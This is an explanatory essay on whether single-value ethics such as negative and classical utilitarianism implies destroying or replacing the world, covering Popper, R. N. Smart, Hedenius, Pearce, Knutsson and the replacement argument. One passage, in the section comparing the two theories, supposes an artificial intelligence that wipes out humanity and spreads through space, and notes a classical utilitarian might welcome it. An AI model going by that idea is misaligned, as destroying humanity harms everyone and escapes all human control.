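# Whether a single value taken to its limit produces outcomes its holders would reject

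## What does it mean to take a single value to its limit?

Single-value ethics is the family of moral views in which only one kind of thing, such as suffering or happiness, matters for its own sake. The best-known are utilitarian views, in which an act is right or wrong because of its effects on everyone's welfare. Critics have long objected that anyone who follows such a view to its limit will endorse acts that its believers would refuse to do.

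Suppose a nurse who has worked on a burns ward for twenty years comes to think that suffering is the only thing that ultimately matters, and that there should be as little of it as possible. Someone offers her a device that would end all suffering by instantly and painlessly killing every creature that can feel. Nobody would be frightened beforehand or left to grieve. By her own measure, the result could hardly be better. If she refuses, she may have misapplied her theory, she may care about something besides the absence of suffering, or her refusal may be a mistake.

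### The theories

Well-being is how well or badly a life, or a moment of a life, goes for the one who lives it. Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act results in the greatest total happiness minus total suffering. Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act results in the least total suffering.

Suppose a population has 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores that world at 90 and an empty one at 0, so would consider the device a disaster. A negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, so prefers the empty world. The device reduces S to zero, the lowest it can go, whereas H − S has no obvious maximum, because there could always be one more happy person.

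Classical utilitarianism counts as single-value ethics, though it may seem to have two values, because it puts happiness and suffering on one scale, with suffering as the negative end. Enough happiness therefore makes up for any amount of suffering.

Other utilitarians have held that a good outcome depends on more than pleasure and pain. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with Bernard Williams), compared Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and G. E. Moore on this point. Bentham thought that pushpin, a children's game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. In Smart's rough algebra, pleasantness for Mill works like x in x × y × z, so other qualities of an experience matter too, but an experience with no pleasure has no value. For Moore it works more like x in (x + 1) × y × z, so a state of mind such as acquiring knowledge can have value with no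 pleasure in it. Bentham's view is plainly single-value ethics and Moore's is not, while Mill's is hard to place.

The nurse's case also depends on what well-being is. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, in an introduction to views that give priority to reducing suffering, point out that if well-being depends on getting what one wants, and not only on how one feels, then death can be bad for a person who wants to go on living. That holds even on a theory that counts nothing as positively good for anyone. A painless device would then still harm everyone who had plans for the next day.

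### Good outcomes, right acts and ways of deciding

A theory of what is good ranks outcomes from better to worse. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right. A method of deciding is whatever a person uses to choose, such as a rule, a habit or a calculation. People arguing about extreme cases often switch from one of these to another.

J. J. C. Smart described the utilitarian as evaluating first the total consequences of each available act and then, on that basis, the acts themselves. The second evaluation follows from the first only with the further claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Philosophers call that claim consequentialism, and someone can reject it while keeping the ranking of outcomes. The nurse could believe that an empty world would be the best outcome and also that she has no right to bring it about. Knutsson and Vinding similarly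 argue that a person can believe both that nothing has positive value and that destroying anything is wrong. They add that the ranking itself may count against using the device. If being destroyed is bad for those destroyed, a world that ended suffering peacefully and by consent would be better than one that ended it by killing.

A decision procedure offers a utilitarian less protection from extreme conclusions than it seems to. A negative utilitarian has good reason to live by the rule "never kill", since people predict consequences badly, especially when they are attached to a plan. But that reason depends on uncertainty, and the offer to the nurse involves none. J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a beneficial rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. If he is right, a utilitarian cannot justify refusing the device by appealing to the rule. She needs a different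 criterion of rightness or a different theory of what is good.

### Three senses of "limit"

Taking a value to its limit can mean pursuing the greatest possible amount of it (or, for a bad thing, the least), extending its scope to all beings at all times, or accepting no restriction on means. In ordinary life, people can do one of these without the others. An anaesthetist aims for no pain at all, but only for one patient, for two hours, and within strict rules about what she may do. A campaign to make slaughter a little less painful in every country has enormous scope but a modest target. An interrogator who tortures one prisoner to spare two others has abandoned the restriction on means for a small reduction in pain.

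The device takes the value to its limit in amount, scope and means at once. The theory's definition already contains these limits, though so contrived an offer may seem an unfair test. In the version that Knutsson and Vinding call strong negative total act-utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if the sum of negative well-being that results from it is at least as small as the sum from any other available act. "At least as small" sets the amount, the sum sets the scope by including everyone, and "any other available act" includes every means available.

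Practical obstacles usually keep a believer in this theory from doing anything alarming. Violence causes fear and grief, plots fail, and survivors retaliate. A limit case is a situation in which nothing stops someone from pursuing a value as far as possible. A critic constructs one by removing these obstacles one at a time.

### What Popper wrote

Discussions of negative utilitarianism usually start from two endnotes in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of liberal democracy. In the first, Popper listed the principles he thought most important to a humanitarian and egalitarian ethics. One was tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, including respect for other people's moral decisions. The next was that all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering, so "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all" should replace "Maximize happiness".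 The last was the fight against tyranny, which meant protecting the other principles through laws and institutions rather than relying on the kindness of people in power. He proposed minimizing suffering as one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and thought that maximizing happiness was likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship.

In the second note, Popper denied that suffering and happiness are symmetrical. He argued that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. He objected to classical utilitarians measuring both on a single scale, and held that one man's pleasure cannot outweigh another man's pain. He also asked that unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, "should be distributed as equally as possible". Someone who cared only about the total would have no reason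 to ask for this, because sharing out a fixed amount of hunger doesn't change the total.

Popper's view of means was also far from the nurse's device. In another note in the same book, he asked whether good ends justify bad means, using the example of a long and bloody civil war fought to establish a world of peace and beauty. He observed that the bad means come first and are nearly certain, while the good end is remote and depends on a theory about causes. He counted scepticism towards one's own theories of that kind among the most important moral duties. He did not rule out harmful means altogether, since surgeons rightly cut off limbs to save lives.

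R. N. Smart, a critic of Popper, introduced the name in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply that turned Popper's formula into a complete theory and objected that it would oblige a ruler with a painless weapon to destroy the human race. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Popper's political philosophy credits Popper with the label, but the phrase appears in neither of his two notes on suffering. J. J. C. Smart (1989), in an essay also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, wrote that his brother had "extracted" the theory from Popper's remarks. He thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian, and that Popper would have been "singularly muddle headed" if he had been one.

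R. N. Smart knew about Popper's other two principles, tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and admitted that his example did not quite work against Popper as it stood. He argued that even benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, so these two principles can be justified by their effects and are not basic in the way the suffering principle is. He added that if they are basic, anyone who takes the suffering principle seriously should override them, but this assumes a ranking that Popper's list does not contain.

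Popper's readers still disagree about how much priority he gave to suffering. The philosopher Toby Ord reported in "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian" (2013) that Popper later replied to R. N. Smart that he had never meant the formula as a criterion of right action, only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding, in his *Point-by-point critique* of that essay (2022), rejects this reading because Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and nowhere confined that duty to officials. The wording of the notes favours Vinding on this point, since Popper introduced his list as principles of ethics and the second note is not about policy in particular. But Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind.

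Jeremy Shearmur (1996), in *Values and Reason*, a chapter of his study of Popper's politics, complains that Popper valued both relieving suffering and individual liberty but gave no indication of what to do when they conflict. Shearmur himself would put liberty first. Such conflicts can't arise in a theory with only one value, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Who counts as a holder

A holder is someone who accepts the value. Critics who claim that a theory's holders would reject its outcomes might mean its founders, the people who hold it now, or those same people after reflection.

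Even the founder of negative utilitarianism is hard to name. Popper supplied the slogan but didn't hold the theory, and R. N. Smart stated the theory to refute it. Vinding argues that the underlying idea, that suffering has a moral weight happiness lacks, is much older than either, and finds it in Epicurus, Buddhist ethics and the nineteenth-century writer Edmund Gurney.

Present adherents of negative utilitarianism may want things that a founder would have disliked. Popper favoured repairing one institution at a time, which he called piecemeal social engineering. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.com, argues that only a global bioengineering project could remove suffering from the whole living world, and calls this an irony that Popper "would not have appreciated". Present adherents also do not all hold the same theory. Vinding cites the philosopher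 Thomas Metzinger, who proposes a "principle of negative utilitarianism", and J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself only as "sort of" a negative utilitarian.

Adherents after reflection are partly hypothetical. Their verdicts are "considered judgements", moral verdicts that survive full information, consistency and reflection. The nurse's recoil from the device tonight does not settle what she would conclude after a month of thought. She might still recoil and drop her theory, or she might decide that she had only been squeamish.

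### The form of the argument

Most of the objections to single-value ethics share one pattern:

1. In situation S, theory T implies that it would be right to bring about outcome O.
2. O is unacceptable: bringing it about in S would not be right.
3. So T is false, or at least incomplete.

Knutsson and Vinding set out the case against negative utilitarianism this way, using the painless killing of all sentient beings on Earth as the act. They note that a defender can dispute each step of the argument.

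A defender who denies step 1 says that the theory does not have the implication. People who stayed alive might prevent more suffering than their deaths would. Or the critic may be criticizing the wrong kind of theory, since a ranking of outcomes implies nothing about right action without a criterion of rightness.

Someone who denies step 2 accepts the outcome. Few people find this comfortable, but it is consistent and may rest on more than stubbornness. Knutsson and Vinding note, about a closely related objection, that intuitions about such choices may be biased or poorly informed, and that abstract cases may reveal little about what to do in the real world.

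If step 3's conclusion is to guide anyone's choice of theory, it needs more support than the first two steps provide. An unacceptable implication might count against T without ruling it out if every rival has worse ones, and Knutsson and Vinding think that classical utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this kind of objection. Whether rejecting an implication can refute a theory at all is a separate dispute. Refuting T also wouldn't show that happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The word "incomplete" allows for Popper's response, which was to keep the concern with suffering but deny that it is the only principle.

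Step 2 also leaves unclear who is judging. R. N. Smart wrote that "we should assuredly regard such an action as wicked", and his "we" meant his readers in general, most of whom had never been negative utilitarians. If the people judging accept T, the argument instead shows that their own beliefs conflict. They must then give up either the theory or the verdict, but the argument doesn't establish which.

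## Does minimising suffering require destroying the world?

The world destruction argument, or elimination argument, is the objection that negative utilitarianism would require killing everyone. Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes it as the most common argument against the theory. Philosophers still return to the two pages by R. N. (Ninian) Smart that introduced it in English, most recently Seyyed Morteza Tabatabaei (2026), in *Reassessing Ninian Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism*. Some steps in Smart's argument need more support than he gave them.

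### R. N. Smart's ruler

In R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism*, a ruler controls a weapon that would destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering in total.
2. Using the weapon would cause no suffering.
3. If the ruler leaves it alone, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
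4. So using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. Using it would be wicked.
6. So the right act is not always the one that leaves the least suffering.

Premise 1 is the theory itself. Premise 2 is a stipulation, and the argument doesn't depend much on it. Smart thought the toothache and illness ahead of most people would usually outweigh a brief pain, so a somewhat painful end could also be justified. Toby Ord's restatement of the argument similarly compares the suffering the destruction would involve with the suffering in everyday life.

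Premise 3 is very modest. It concerns only people alive on the day, and it would be true if just one of them were going to have a headache. The ruler would have the duty even if he believed that nearly everyone's life is wonderful.

Step 4 has a gap. Smart's weapon reduces suffering overall only if nothing else gets worse once humans are gone, and it leaves the animals alive. Smart called the ruler a saviour of the animals too, but gave no argument for this. A negative utilitarian must also compare the weapon with the ruler's other options, unless it would permanently end all suffering, since no option could do better than that. The nurse's device, which kills every creature that can feel, comes closer to doing so than Smart's weapon does.

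Smart relied on his readers' agreement for step 5, but he also suggested that a utilitarian might agree because many of the lives destroyed would probably have contained happiness. In a footnote he wondered whether conscious experience is so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, but admitted that the metaphysics of this feeling are odd.

Smart also applied the theory to single killings. On this view, a painless death benefits the victim by sparing him future suffering, so the only reasons against murder are indirect, such as the family's grief, the loss of a breadwinner and the disorder of a society that permits it. Smart answered that mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, and that a state could license killings to keep order. His point about mourning is weak because irrational grief hurts as much as rational grief, and a negative utilitarian has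 to count it. But destroying the world is a harder case for the theory than a single murder, because when everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve or to live in disorder.

Smart used the same fact against Popper's other two principles, tolerance and resistance to tyranny. His case against tyranny rested on its long-run effects, and there would be none after the weapon killed everyone. This argument succeeds only if later misery is the only reason to oppose tyranny. One could also object that no ruler has the authority to decide for everyone whether they live, which doesn't depend on there being a future.

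So the argument is an objection to the theory more than to Popper, who did not hold it. J. J. C. Smart reports that H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins, who debated the subject in a symposium, both rejected the theory as his brother had formulated it.

### Hedenius's version

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the argument three years before R. N. Smart, as an objection to his own beliefs. Bo Petersson (2009), in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*, reconstructs it from an essay in Hedenius's book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues", 1955).

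Hedenius began by asking whether human life as a whole is good. This seemed impossible to answer, since nobody knows enough about the past and future to add up all the good and evil. He then decided that the sum was unnecessary, because some evils, such as a child being slowly tormented to death, are so heavy that no amount of good can make up for them. He called this the norm of the weight of evil. Since such things happen on a large scale, he concluded that human life as a whole is bad. He also held that one has a duty to abolish a bad thing if one can, provided that doing so doesn't worsen the balance of good and evil elsewhere, and he thought that the universe apart from human beings was neither good nor bad. It followed that anyone who could end humanity quickly enough ought to do it, though Hedenius wrote that he could hardly imagine anything more absurd.

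He was not a negative utilitarian. As Petersson shows, he counted knowledge, friendship, love and beauty as good in themselves. The argument therefore applies to more views than Smart's paper suggests. It works even if happiness has value, as long as some actual evils can't be made up for, and many people who would never call themselves negative utilitarians believe that.

Hedenius kept his pessimism but proposed in 1955 that past good and evil should count for much less than present good and evil. Any verdict on life would then depend on when the person judging lives, so he concluded that no generation has the right to make its own verdict final. The discounting does little to support that conclusion, because past suffering is the same whatever anyone does now and so drops out of any comparison between acts. The conclusion relies on a second moral principle, that later people's judgements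 deserve respect.

In a later essay he ruled that the duty to abolish bad things does not apply to life as a whole. He admitted that a view he sympathized with had an absurd consequence, and said that we must adjust principles to fit what people can accept. He was frank about what he believed, but he gave no independent reason for drawing the line there.

### Paradise and the pinprick

Knutsson distinguishes two versions of the objection. In the first, which he calls Elimination, the world is as it is now, and someone can painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth. In the second, Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise that would contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief, if it continued, and someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. Negative utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases.

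A negative utilitarian can defend her view fairly well against the first version by pointing to the torture, famine and factory farms in the world as it is. The second version removes this defence because the paradise contains almost no suffering.

In *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), David Pearce, a philosopher sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, imagines a world where the only unpleasant experience is a single pinprick. He asks whether it would really be better if life had never arisen there.

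To see what each theory implies, suppose a billion people have 1,000 units of happiness each and a pinprick causes 0.001 units of suffering.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy people and one pinprick | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 999,999,999,999.999 |
| The same people and no pinprick | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Happiness and suffering in balance, plus one pinprick | 1,000 | 1,000.001 | −0.001 |
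| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the happy future with the pinprick to the empty one by almost a trillion units, while a negative utilitarian prefers the empty one by a thousandth of a unit. The negative utilitarian would still prefer the empty future if the happiness were a million times greater or the pinprick a million times milder.

Without the pinprick, the paradise and the empty future both contain no suffering. On this theory, an act is right if it leaves no more suffering than any alternative, so killing everyone in the flawless paradise would still be permissible, though no longer a duty.

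The third row gives Pearce's mirror image of his own case. If happiness and suffering balance exactly, one more pinprick makes a classical utilitarian prefer the empty world. On any theory that ranks outcomes by a total, a small difference can decide an enormous question. Letting the pinprick outweigh a trillion units of happiness is peculiar to negative utilitarianism.

Pearce considered saying that a pinprick is pain but not suffering, because it lacks the emotional distress of torture or bereavement. He thought this looked ad hoc, since the fate of the world would then depend on an arbitrary line between pain and suffering. The alternative is to accept that preventing even a pinprick would justify destroying the world. Pearce observed that almost everyone would take that as a refutation of the theory, but he did not entirely trust their reaction. Our moral intuitions evolved because they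 helped spread our genes, so an intuition can be strong without being well founded. He added that most people who feel sure that no suffering could justify ending the world have never experienced the worst suffering.

A less drastic answer is to count death as a harm to anyone who wants to go on living, as granted in the last section. Killing a billion contented people then does them far more harm than a pinprick would, so a negative utilitarian must leave the paradise alone. This answer protects the actual world much less well, because killing everyone now alive would harm each of them once but prevent all the suffering of every later generation.

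The pinprick case combines two objections to negative utilitarianism, that it permits killing and that it gives too much weight to trivial harms. "Bliss versus Torture", a case from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, raises only the second. Magnus Vinding quotes it in his reply to Gustafsson, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering. The same people live for the same length of time in both outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture while the others feel neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture contains as much suffering as a billion pinpricks, then with more than a billion people negative utilitarianism favours the torture. Nobody dies early in this case, so a defence that deals only with killing does not address it. Vinding answers that classical utilitarianism faces worse examples of the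 same kind.

### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct from Being Extinct. Going extinct is a process or event, which may involve terror, pain and early death. Being extinct is the state that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead, and a person can mind either without minding the other.

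R. N. Smart did not separate the ruler's act from the empty world that follows it. "Wicked" describes the act, but the lost happiness that Smart offered as an explanation is a feature of the empty world. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and the last people died contentedly in old age, an enormous amount of future happiness would still be lost, though nobody would have killed anyone. Henry Sidgwick, a classical utilitarian, wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. If a reader sees nothing wrong with that refusal, their objection must have been to the ruler's killing, and lost happiness does not explain why the ruler is wicked.

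A negative utilitarian cannot object to extinction as an outcome, because no world contains less suffering than an empty one. She can object only to the harm people undergo in the process, and the victims in the elimination argument feel nothing by stipulation. Unless she thinks death itself is bad for people, she cannot count the killing against the act. She could add a prohibition on killing, but that would change her criterion of rightness, and she would no longer be a negative utilitarian. Most defenders of the view have tried to do without such a prohibition.

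### Would there be less suffering?

Some defenders deny that destroying the world would reduce suffering, and Knutsson collects their reasons. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of whose lives are probably bad because animals commonly have many offspring, most of which die young. If every sentient being on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again, a point that Acton, Watkins and J. J. C. Smart all made. If humans survived, they might one day help wild animals and reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe.

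Other considerations suggest that human extinction might reduce suffering. A surviving humanity might carry suffering to other planets and multiply it there, and a new civilization might not have time to evolve before Earth became uninhabitable. Knutsson doesn't claim to know which considerations are stronger. Pearce thought the practical question was easier, because merely contemplating the world's destruction would cause distress and a negative utilitarian who argued for it would be bound to fail. By her own theory, then, she should oppose it. She also has tactical reasons to cooperate with people who want the world to continue.

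The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström, then working from a utilitarian standpoint, made a related reply to Hedenius in 1978. He argued that even if the future looks bad, we ought to make it good instead of ending it, if we can. Hedenius asked what "can" meant. In an interview with Knutsson (2019), Bergström said he had meant that some alternative action would make the future good. When Knutsson pressed him, he agreed that many people would have to take part. He said Hedenius should have answered that, since he couldn't make the future good by himself, his own principles required him to make humanity go extinct. A theory about what each agent should do compares the options open to that agent, and one person can't choose what humanity does together.

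All these replies concern how the theory applies in practice. They may well show that no living negative utilitarian has reason to want the world destroyed, which matters a good deal if the worry is that believers are dangerous. But they don't change the theory's criterion of rightness, so a critic can stipulate a case in which everything that can feel is killed, no sentient life evolves again, and nobody elsewhere needs help. The defender must then accept that the killing would be right in that case.

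They also give an odd reason for restraint. On this account, killing every human being is wrong because the animals would be left behind, or because new creatures might one day appear. Someone who hesitated for that reason would hesitate less as the destruction became more complete, whereas most people who call the ruler wicked would hesitate more.

### Good dispositions

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought people should not normally reason as utilitarians. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he described two levels of thought. At the intuitive level we follow firm principles, such as those against killing and lying, and feel guilty when we break them. At the critical level we ask which principles and habits would have the best results for people as they are. A good person will have absorbed such a horror of killing that she would not use the nurse's device, and a negative utilitarian can approve of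 her for refusing.

Knutsson gives three reasons why appealing to Hare's two levels does not answer the elimination argument. First, the levels concern how people should think, but an act is still right if it has the best results, so killing everyone could be right even if no decent person would do it. Second, the best dispositions differ from person to person, and it might be best for at least one person, perhaps a president, to be prepared to act when the stakes were vast. Third, if people should ever stop and calculate, a choice about the whole world seems like a time to do so.

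The first of these is decisive. The other two are less secure, because the size of the stakes supports both sides of the argument. A mistaken calculation about the whole world could never be corrected, and someone known to be open to such a conclusion would frighten everyone else. It may be best that nobody has the disposition Knutsson describes, but that is again a claim about the safest way to decide.

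Hare's theory gives the negative utilitarian more help with step 5, the verdict that the act is wicked. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978), Hare imagined a man who does right to break a promise to his children, and asked whether someone who could do it without a twinge would be morally worse than most of us. If so, we can think badly of a person without thinking that his act was wrong. A negative utilitarian might say that anyone who could press the button calmly, as the ruler does, has something badly wrong with him, and that our horror is a reaction to this. Hare also refused to let intuitions settle arguments at the critical level, because they need testing themselves. We learned our horror of killing in a world where killing nearly always causes misery, so that horror may be a poor guide to an imaginary world where killing causes none.

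This explains why the act feels wicked but does not show that the feeling is mistaken. The nurse may understand that nobody will suffer and that none of her habits are at risk, and still think it wrong to end several billion lives without asking. If so, explaining where she learned this belief gives her little reason to abandon it.

### The lesser evil

Other defenders accept that killing everyone would be right in the stipulated case and try to make the conclusion easier to believe. Knutsson considers this perhaps the best argument available to a negative utilitarian. He thinks killing to prevent more bad things from happening is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. People kill badly injured animals to spare them pain, and police officers kill attackers to protect the public. On this view, destroying the world would be regrettable in the same way, but still better than what would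 otherwise happen. Killing to make room for more happiness seems to him a much poorer excuse.

To show how much suffering there is to prevent, Knutsson cites two sets of estimates of the lifetime welfare of farm animals in the United States, one by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and one by the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Both use a scale from −10 to 10.

| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
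|---|---|---|
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Dairy cattle | 4 | 0 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |

Shields also gave fish −7. The low scores matter most because chickens, hens and fish are kept in the greatest numbers. Knutsson describes the figures as judgement calls and thinks Norwood's are too optimistic. Shields and Norwood differ by eleven points on chickens raised for meat, which is more than half the scale. The table is therefore better evidence that many animals live badly than of how much suffering there is.

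The comparison with accepted killings is weaker than it looks. Killing an injured animal spares that animal pain, usually when it has no good alternative, and killing an attacker stops someone who threatens other people. Most of those who would die if the world were destroyed are neither in hopeless pain nor threatening anyone, and many would refuse if asked. A closer parallel would be killing a healthy stranger to prevent the torture of others, which far fewer people accept.

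The argument also works only if there is a large evil to prevent. It has some force against Elimination, where that evil includes everything in Knutsson's table and much more. In Pearce's case the only evil to prevent is a pinprick, and only someone who already accepted the theory would call a billion deaths the lesser evil. Since this reply defends the criterion of rightness itself, it has to hold in every case the criterion covers.

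### Is anything good lost?

Knutsson's own reply concerns the theory of value underlying the criterion. He denies that anyone has ever had an experience above neutral. In his view, experiences either feel bad or are free of anything bad. He doesn't object to calling an afternoon at a spa pleasant, but he takes the word to mean that the usual discomforts are gone. Looking back on the major accomplishments of his life, he finds mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next, and nothing he would call positive in itself. He compares his view with that of Epicurus, who held that the highest pleasure is tranquillity and the absence of pain, and that this pleasure can vary but not increase.

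If he is right, every entry in the happiness column of the earlier table becomes zero. The billion happy people simply have nothing wrong with them, except for the one who gets a pinprick. A classical utilitarian who subtracted suffering from happiness would have no happiness to count, and would rank the futures exactly as a negative utilitarian does. R. N. Smart's explanation of why the ruler is wicked would also fail, because there would have been no positive enjoyment to lose.

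The evidence for such a sweeping claim is thin. Knutsson reports what he finds when he examines his own experience, but many people report something different when they listen to music or fall in love. He suggests that he and they are choosing different labels for the experience, rather than insisting that they are mistaken about themselves, and he is unsure what more there is to say. But if the disagreement is only about labels, it can't settle how much would be lost. A woman absorbed in a piece of music may have no discomfort to relieve and still prefer the music to an hour of dreamless sleep. Calling her experience neutral doesn't explain why she should be indifferent between the two.

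A reader who accepts Knutsson's view of experience may still think the ruler does wrong. The people he kills have children to bring up and work to finish, and they have not agreed to die. These objections are about what he does to them, and they would hold even if nobody's life ever rose above neutral.

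## Does maximising happiness avoid the problem?

A classical utilitarian would condemn R. N. Smart's ruler as long as the future was expected to contain more happiness than suffering. But she condemns him for the happiness he destroys, and other happy beings could make up for that loss. If someone kills everyone and fills the world with happier creatures, she seems to have no grounds to object.

### The replacement argument

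Dale Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, called this objection the Replacement Argument. It is meant to show that a utilitarian "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive" if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because of this argument and the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living are better than fewer excellent ones.

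In Jamieson's version, the new people are exactly as happy as those killed, so total happiness is the same and the killing is permissible but not required. If the new people were slightly happier, the killing would be a duty.

A smaller version of the argument began as a defence of eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen pointed out that if nobody ate meat, farmers would breed far fewer animals. Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. On this argument, a meat eater deprives one animal of its life but causes another to exist, and nothing is lost overall if the second life is as pleasant as the rest of the first would have been. In 1979 Singer had accepted that animals without self-awareness might be replaceable, but denied that persons are. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain can't easily make that distinction, because self-awareness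 doesn't increase a given amount of pleasure. Bentham thought the main reason against murder was the terror it causes in other people, but that reason doesn't apply when everyone dies at once, and neither does the grief of survivors.

### Knutsson's three cases

Knutsson collects three cases in which classical utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right. In the first, the future will contain more suffering than happiness if life continues, and someone can painlessly end all life. J. J. C. Smart thought a classical utilitarian could want to destroy the world only if, like Schopenhauer, they believed that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that the implication holds even if nobody alive today is miserable, as long as later generations will be miserable enough to outweigh everything good.

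In the second case, Suboptimal Earth, someone kills all humans, or every sentient creature on the planet, and replaces them with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, so that the future total of well-being is greater. In the third, Suboptimal Paradise, the people killed live in a paradise with no suffering, and their replacements have more well-being in total. In both cases the gain may be very slight.

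Suppose the present population's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and a larger replacement population's future would contain 200 and 90.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present population | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| The replacement population | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Both populations | 300 | 130 | 170 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

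If the choice is between the first two rows, a classical utilitarian must favour killing and replacing everyone, because that gives a total of 110 rather than 60. This is true even if the killing is painful. If it caused 45 units of suffering, more than the present population would ever have suffered, the total would be 65, still higher than 60.

A negative utilitarian thinks replacement is worse than leaving people alone, by 90 to 40, but she ranks the empty world above both.

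If the new beings could live alongside the old ones, as in the third row, a classical utilitarian would want both, and killing anyone would be wrong. So the replacement argument applies only when there isn't enough room or energy for everyone, or when the present population would get in the way. That is plausible, since resources are finite and people use a lot of them.

### Are the two theories equally exposed?

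Knutsson argues that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against classical utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism. He thinks it is a mistake to reject negative utilitarianism because it permits killing everyone and then adopt classical utilitarianism, which also permits it.

One of his reasons is that some killings are right under classical utilitarianism but wrong under negative utilitarianism. The replacement in the table is an example, because it adds 50 units of suffering. But this gives the negative theory only a small advantage. Someone who can kill everyone and create a new population can probably also kill everyone and create nobody, and under negative utilitarianism they should do that.

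Knutsson also compares how likely it is, under negative and classical utilitarianism, that killing everyone would ever be the best available act. He doubts the common assumption that destroying humanity would be easier than destroying and replacing it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a sufficiently deadly pathogen would be extremely hard to make, while an artificial intelligence that wiped out humanity might spread through space and create vast numbers of sentient beings. A negative utilitarian would have strong reason to fear that outcome, whereas a classical utilitarian might welcome it. Still, Knutsson thinks the classical utilitarian would probably do better to develop AI carefully and peacefully, because a failed attempt could forfeit enormous happiness or produce enormous suffering. He considers the two theories roughly even on this point but doesn't claim to have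 settled it.

A more unusual defence relies on the size of the universe. If there are many agents elsewhere who reason as you do but have different values, your decision to kill everyone is some evidence that they will also do things that are terrible by your standards. That possibility could make the killing worse in expectation than refraining. Knutsson finds that this argument defends both theories equally well, and that Hare's advice to cultivate good dispositions does too.

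Knutsson's conclusion is fair as far as killing is concerned, but it doesn't make the theories equally plausible. Two theories with equally bad implications may both be false. He also sets aside the separate objection that negative utilitarianism gives too much weight to suffering, and the theories differ greatly on this point. A classical utilitarian counts the end of the present population as a loss of 60 units, which something else must make up for, while a negative utilitarian counts it as a gain of 40. The classical theory is at least compatible with a person's belief that her own life is worth living.

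The problem also extends beyond utilitarianism. Knutsson imagines a theory that values beauty as well as well-being and treats courage as a virtue valuable in itself. Its adherents might still have to destroy the world if they could do so courageously and replace it with a happier and more beautiful one.

### Replies to the replacement argument

In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (2019), Richard Ngo put Suboptimal Earth to readers of a forum for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. Carl Shulman answered that utilitarians should bind themselves not to act in this way, because they can achieve more by cooperating with people who have other values than by fighting them. He added that the Earth is tiny compared with the space available for future beings, so it would be absurdly single-minded not to leave even one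 galaxy out of billions for those who already exist.

Knutsson asked about a dictator powerful enough not to need anyone's cooperation. Shulman replied that even he might be living in a computer simulation designed to test him, or might one day meet aliens who cared how he had behaved. He conceded that if these possibilities were stipulated away, the dictator would commit atrocities. Shulman said at the outset that he is not a utilitarian, and that he would reject replacement even without the practical reasons against it. A strict utilitarian can't reject it without those reasons, because she counts giving up even one galaxy in billions as a loss, though a very small one. Once the practical reasons for accepting that loss are gone, she has to take the galaxy back.

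*Against Animal Replaceability* offers a reply from within utilitarianism. It argues that the good of a new animal's life can make up for killing an existing one only if that good is a consequence of the killing. But a farmer who kills a pig has not yet bred another. The new pig's life results from the whole sequence of killing and then breeding, and on this view the consequences of a sequence are not consequences of each act within it. The killing therefore has only the bad effect of ending a life. This argument may count against killing the pig, but it has little force in Suboptimal Earth, where the killer could build a machine that both kills and creates the replacements when he presses one button. It also seems odd that causing the same deaths and births would be wrong if it took two buttons but right if it took one.

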